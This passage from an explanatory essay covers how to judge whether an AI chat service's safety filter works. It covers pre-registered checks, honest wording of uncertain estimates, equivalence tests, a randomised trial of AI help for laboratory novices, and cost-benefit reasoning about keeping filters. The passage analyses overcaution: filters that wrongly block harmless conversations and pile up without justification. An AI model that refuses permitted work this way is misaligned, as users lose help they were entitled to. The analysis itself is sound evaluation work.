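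*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a study of safeguards for AI biology assistants, shows how strict such a plan can be. The researchers wanted to check whether their findings held for another company's model. They froze the protocol, and an outside service timestamped it on 12 August 2026. The protocol allowed only one model, with no replacement, and that model turned out to be unavailable. The researchers stopped and reported that the check was incomplete and gave no evidence either way. With a looser plan, they could have tried one model after another until they liked the result.

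A check is informative only if it could have produced a different result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, requires developers to state what results would have significantly changed their conclusion. Before the launch, the chat service could state in writing that it will not credit the filter for a drop in targeted harm if untargeted harm falls as much.

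The last item in the table matters because ten independent analyses of a useless filter would produce at least one significant result 40% of the time. Even honest analysts get different results from the same data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites a large project in the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original study, but only 34% closely matched its estimate.

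### Three wordings for one result

The chat service could describe its four weeks of data in any of these ways:

| Wording | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Our new filter prevents 15% of harmful responses." | Presents an uncertain estimate as a fact |
| "Harmful responses fell by 15% after we launched the filter, although the fall was not statistically significant." | True, but readers can't tell whether a large effect is still possible |
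| "We estimate that the filter changed the number of harmful responses by −15 a week, compared with the four weeks before (95% interval −43 to +13). The comparison could reliably detect only a fall of 40 or more. A model update shortly before the launch may also have affected the result." | None, though it is longer |

The third wording is close to a template in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. The template has slots for the population, the estimate and its interval, the outcome, the comparison and the period, and ends with a statement of where the finding might not apply. It is meant to expose overclaiming, because a claim that doesn't fit the slots usually goes beyond the evidence.

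A fourth wording, "the filter had no effect", is as wrong as the first, because the data fit a filter that prevents 40 harmful responses a week about as well as they fit one that adds 10.

### Testing for the absence of a material effect

A precise study can show that an effect is too small to matter, though not that it is exactly zero. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends an equivalence test for this purpose.

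The operator first decides how small a change would be immaterial, say fewer than 10 harmful responses a week in either direction. It then runs two one-sided tests, one against a fall of 10 and the other against a rise of 10:

z₁ = (estimate + 10) / standard error

z₂ = (estimate − 10) / standard error

The effect counts as immaterial at the 5% level if z₁ is at least 1.645 and z₂ is at most −1.645, which is equivalent to the whole 90% interval lying between −10 and +10. For the filter, the standard error is 14.1, so z₁ is −0.35 and z₂ is −1.77. The data are therefore evidence against a rise of 10 or more, but a fall of 10 or more remains possible.

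Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes four possible results when an analyst runs this test alongside the ordinary one. The table gives an invented example of each:

| Estimate | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −8 to +4 | −9 to +5 | No material effect |
| −5 | −8 to −2 | −9 to −1 | A real effect, but an immaterial one |
| −30 | −40 to −20 | −42 to −18 | A real effect, and a material one |
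| −15 | −38 to +8 | −43 to +13 | Undetermined |

The chat service is in the last row. By Lakens' formula, an 80% chance of showing that a truly useless filter has no material effect would take

2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² × (20/10)² = 69 weeks

on each side of the launch, if the weeks are independent. Detecting a true fall of 10 with the ordinary test would take almost as long, 63 weeks.

The result depends heavily on the bounds. Tomek and colleagues want researchers to state and justify them, and suggest asking what size of effect would change a decision. Lakens suggests that psychologists with no such basis use the smallest effect their study has the power to detect. That rule would be dangerous for a safety measure, because the less data an operator collected, the wider the bounds would be and the easier it would be to dismiss the safeguard. With four weeks of data on each side, the bounds would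 be about ±41, and the filter's 90% interval of −38 to +8 would lie inside them. The operator could then call the filter "equivalent to no filter", although it might be preventing a third of all harmful responses.

The bounds needn't be symmetrical either. An operator that only wants to know whether it can safely switch off the filter needs just the first test, which checks whether a worthwhile fall can be ruled out.

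### A trial of AI help for laboratory novices

AI companies filter some biology questions because they assume the answers would help people make dangerous viruses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of that assumption in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus, using harmless materials. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

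The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

In percentage points, the difference is −1.4, and a standard interval for small counts runs from about −10 to +7. That rules out the 15-point rise, from 12% to 27%, that experts and skilled forecasters had predicted. It also rules out the rise from 18.8% to 40.4% that Hong and colleagues had used to set the size of their trial. But it does not rule out a doubling of the success rate. So few people succeeded without AI that a doubling would bring the rate to only 13%, a rise of less than 7 points. The trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds.

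Because so few participants finished, the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in the trial in a model they had not planned. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The two intervals have the same upper limit by coincidence.) An increase of more than 2.6 times is therefore unlikely. AI could still slightly reduce the chance of success, and the interval implies a probability of about one in eight that AI at least doubles it.

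Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" completion. That is fair if "substantially" means the 15-point increase that forecasters expected. If it means a doubling, the trial fails the equivalence test, because the 90% interval for the main outcome extends to a ratio of about 2.2. Hong and colleagues also report that participants with AI did better at 21 of 22 monitored steps. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed all the earlier ones, so a few people who started well can raise the figures for many steps.

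The trial's reporting is a good model because the researchers disclosed several changes to their plan that could have affected the main result. They let participants who had not passed a pipetting test go on to the core tasks, lowered the amount of DNA required in the DNA task and the threshold for successful virus production by 80% each, and replaced the statistical test with one suited to small counts. They made all of these changes before learning who had used AI, so they couldn't have chosen them to favour either side.

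Newer models may help novices more than the models in the trial did. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the DNA task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, using participants' notebooks and conversations. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, of whom 12 succeeded. But 27 people in the AI group used the wrong DNA fragments in their last attempt and four others used the wrong method, so only 29 could have succeeded. This raises the success rate from 21% to 41%. Bad advice from the models was therefore probably a larger obstacle than it had seemed, and the reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Only another trial can show whether better advice leads more novices to finish.

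Results from computer-based tasks are in the same direction. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, though such tasks leave out the manual work that stopped many of the laboratory participants. Trials in this field become outdated quickly. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the median randomised trial in medicine tests a model that is already 21 months old.

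### Whether to keep the filter

The operator can't wait for certainty, and a significance test can't make the decision, because it takes no account of costs. Suppose reviewers find that the filter wrongly blocks 2,000 harmless conversations a week. Using the estimate of 15 harmful responses prevented, keeping the filter pays if preventing one harmful response is worth more than

2,000 / 15 = 133 wrongful blocks

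The estimate of 15 may well be too high. According to a project that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites, effects in the social and behavioural sciences typically shrink to less than half their original size when other researchers repeat the study. An operator can allow for this with a prior, a statement of how large an effect it considered plausible before seeing the data. A sceptic might think that most filters do little, and choose a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10. The combined estimate is then

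15 × 10² / (10² + 14.1²) = 15 × 1/3 = 5

The data get a weight of only one third because they are noisier than the prior. Keeping the filter is now justified only if preventing one harmful response matters more than avoiding 400 wrongful blocks (2,000 / 5).

A different prior gives a different answer. If a replay had shown the filter blocking 20 of 100 stored harmful responses, the operator might centre the prior on a fall of 20 instead:

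| Prior | Estimated fall per week | Wrongful blocks per harmful response prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 133 |
| Centred on no effect, standard deviation 10 | 5 | 400 |
| Centred on a fall of 20, standard deviation 10 | 18 | 109 |

For many kinds of harm, the choice of prior doesn't change the decision. If the filter blocks insults, and the operator would accept no more than 50 wrongful blocks to prevent one insult, it should drop the filter whichever row it believes. If the filter blocks encouragement to commit suicide, most people would accept far more than 400 wrongful blocks to prevent one case, so the operator should keep the filter even though the p-value is 0.29.

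If an operator would accept between 109 and 400 wrongful blocks to prevent one harmful response, the decision depends on its prior. More data is most useful when the decision is close. For example, a sceptical operator that would accept 450 wrongful blocks should keep the filter for now, but there is a 47% chance that the true fall in harmful responses is too small to justify the wrongful blocks. A randomised trial could easily change that decision.

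Some wrongful blocks do more harm than others, but the calculation counts them all equally. A student who has to rephrase a question loses a minute, while someone in distress may give up on getting help. The operator should look at a sample of the blocked conversations before deciding how much weight to give a wrongful block.

### Who has to prove what

An operator that would rather not assign a value to harm can use a burden of proof instead. It could keep a filter only if the data show that it reduces harm, or drop a filter only if the data show that it prevents fewer than 10 harmful responses a week. When the evidence is weak, the choice between these rules largely determines whether the filter stays. With four weeks of data on each side of the comparison, an operator using the first rule would drop a filter that truly prevents 20 harmful responses a week 71% of the time, and one using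 the second would keep a useless filter 83% of the time.

The case for keeping unproven safeguards is strongest when the harm is severe. Severe harms are usually too rare for counts to show an effect in time, and removing a safeguard that works could allow an attack that nobody can undo, while an operator that keeps a useless one can still remove it later. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone uses the service to carry out a mass killing, and a 10% chance that a safeguard would stop it. If the safeguard makes 2,000 wrongful blocks a week, it would make about 100 million for each attack it prevents. If each block wastes five minutes, that is about 1,000 years of people's time, roughly what the victims would lose in an attack that killed a few dozen people.

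Both probabilities in this argument are guesses, and suitable guesses would justify almost any safeguard. If the chance of stopping the attack were one in a thousand, the cost would be a hundred times as high. Anyone who relies on the argument therefore needs some evidence for the second probability, such as a test in which the safeguard stopped capable attackers.

Safeguards that nobody has to justify also accumulate. Ten filters that each wrongly block 2,000 different conversations a week would together block 1% of all conversations. Each new filter has less harm left to prevent, so its effect is harder to detect, and none fails badly enough for anyone to remove it. A co-author of the laboratory trial notes in a post for METR (2026) that wrongful refusals of scientific questions will matter more as AI becomes more useful to scientists.

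The same post treats building a safeguard and relying on it as separate decisions. Filters for dangerous biology probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that starts only after a trial has shown the danger will be too late. The author accepts waiting for evidence before tightening safeguards if the company can still change a released model and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. Neither condition holds for a very capable model whose weights anyone can download, because the company can't recall it.

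It makes sense to require less evidence for safeguards against more severe harms. An operator should keep a filter against insults only if a randomised trial shows a benefit. The operator can keep a safeguard against mass killing without evidence from live use, but the safeguard should have to pass tests, and the operator should set a review date and say in advance what result would lead to its removal. The laboratory trial would not justify removing biology filters, because it did not rule out a doubling and it tested models that companies have since replaced.

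*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter p-value threshold of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI. That is sensible for an announcement that others will repeat, but a team that used it to decide which safeguards to keep would discard even more of the useful ones, because it raises the smallest effect that the four-week comparison can reliably detect from 40 to 52 harmful responses a week.

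It also helps to agree beforehand on what a result would mean. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters estimated a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future study found a fivefold benefit from AI. Their estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they learned the actual trial's result and saw one another's forecasts.

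### Making the next filter easier to assess

Much of the chat service's uncertainty came from the way it launched the filter. If the next filter has to reach users in stages anyway, the operator can randomize the order, which takes almost no extra effort and provides a comparison group.

The operator should also avoid launching two changes together, as it nearly did with the filter and the new model. If it can't wait, it can randomly divide users into four groups that get neither change, only the first, only the second, or both. Each change then reaches half of all users, so the operator can estimate the average effect of each as precisely as if it had tested that change alone. Finding out whether the two changes interfere with each other takes about four times as many users.

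The system or people counting harmful responses have to apply the same standard throughout the comparison. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026), which evaluates a system for matching patients with medical trials, fixed the model, prompts, code and settings before most of its tests. It treats any substantive change to the system as a new version that needs fresh validation before clinical use. Human reviewers' standards are harder to keep fixed, but the operator can check for changes by mixing the same 50 stored responses into their queue every month. If they confirm 40 as harmful one month and 32 the next, their standard has shifted enough to make an ineffective filter appear to prevent a fifth of all harm.

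Some effects are too small for any one company to measure. If five services of the same size each ran the four-week comparison on a similar filter, the average of their estimates would have a standard error of 6.3 instead of 14.1. Together they could detect a fall of 18% instead of 40%. For an outcome that occurs twice a week at each service, five companies running randomised trials could detect a fall of a fifth in eight months instead of 3.4 years. The companies would have to define harm in the same way and publish their counts and standard errors. They should also launch on different dates, because a scandal could affect all five comparisons if they launched in the same month. And they would have to register each comparison before it starts, or the pooled results would over-represent filters that happened to do well.

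The METR post proposes running larger trials about twice a year, possibly with joint funding from the AI companies. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, during which the companies kept releasing new models. Most of the cost is fixed, so once a team has recruited participants, it can add another model cheaply.
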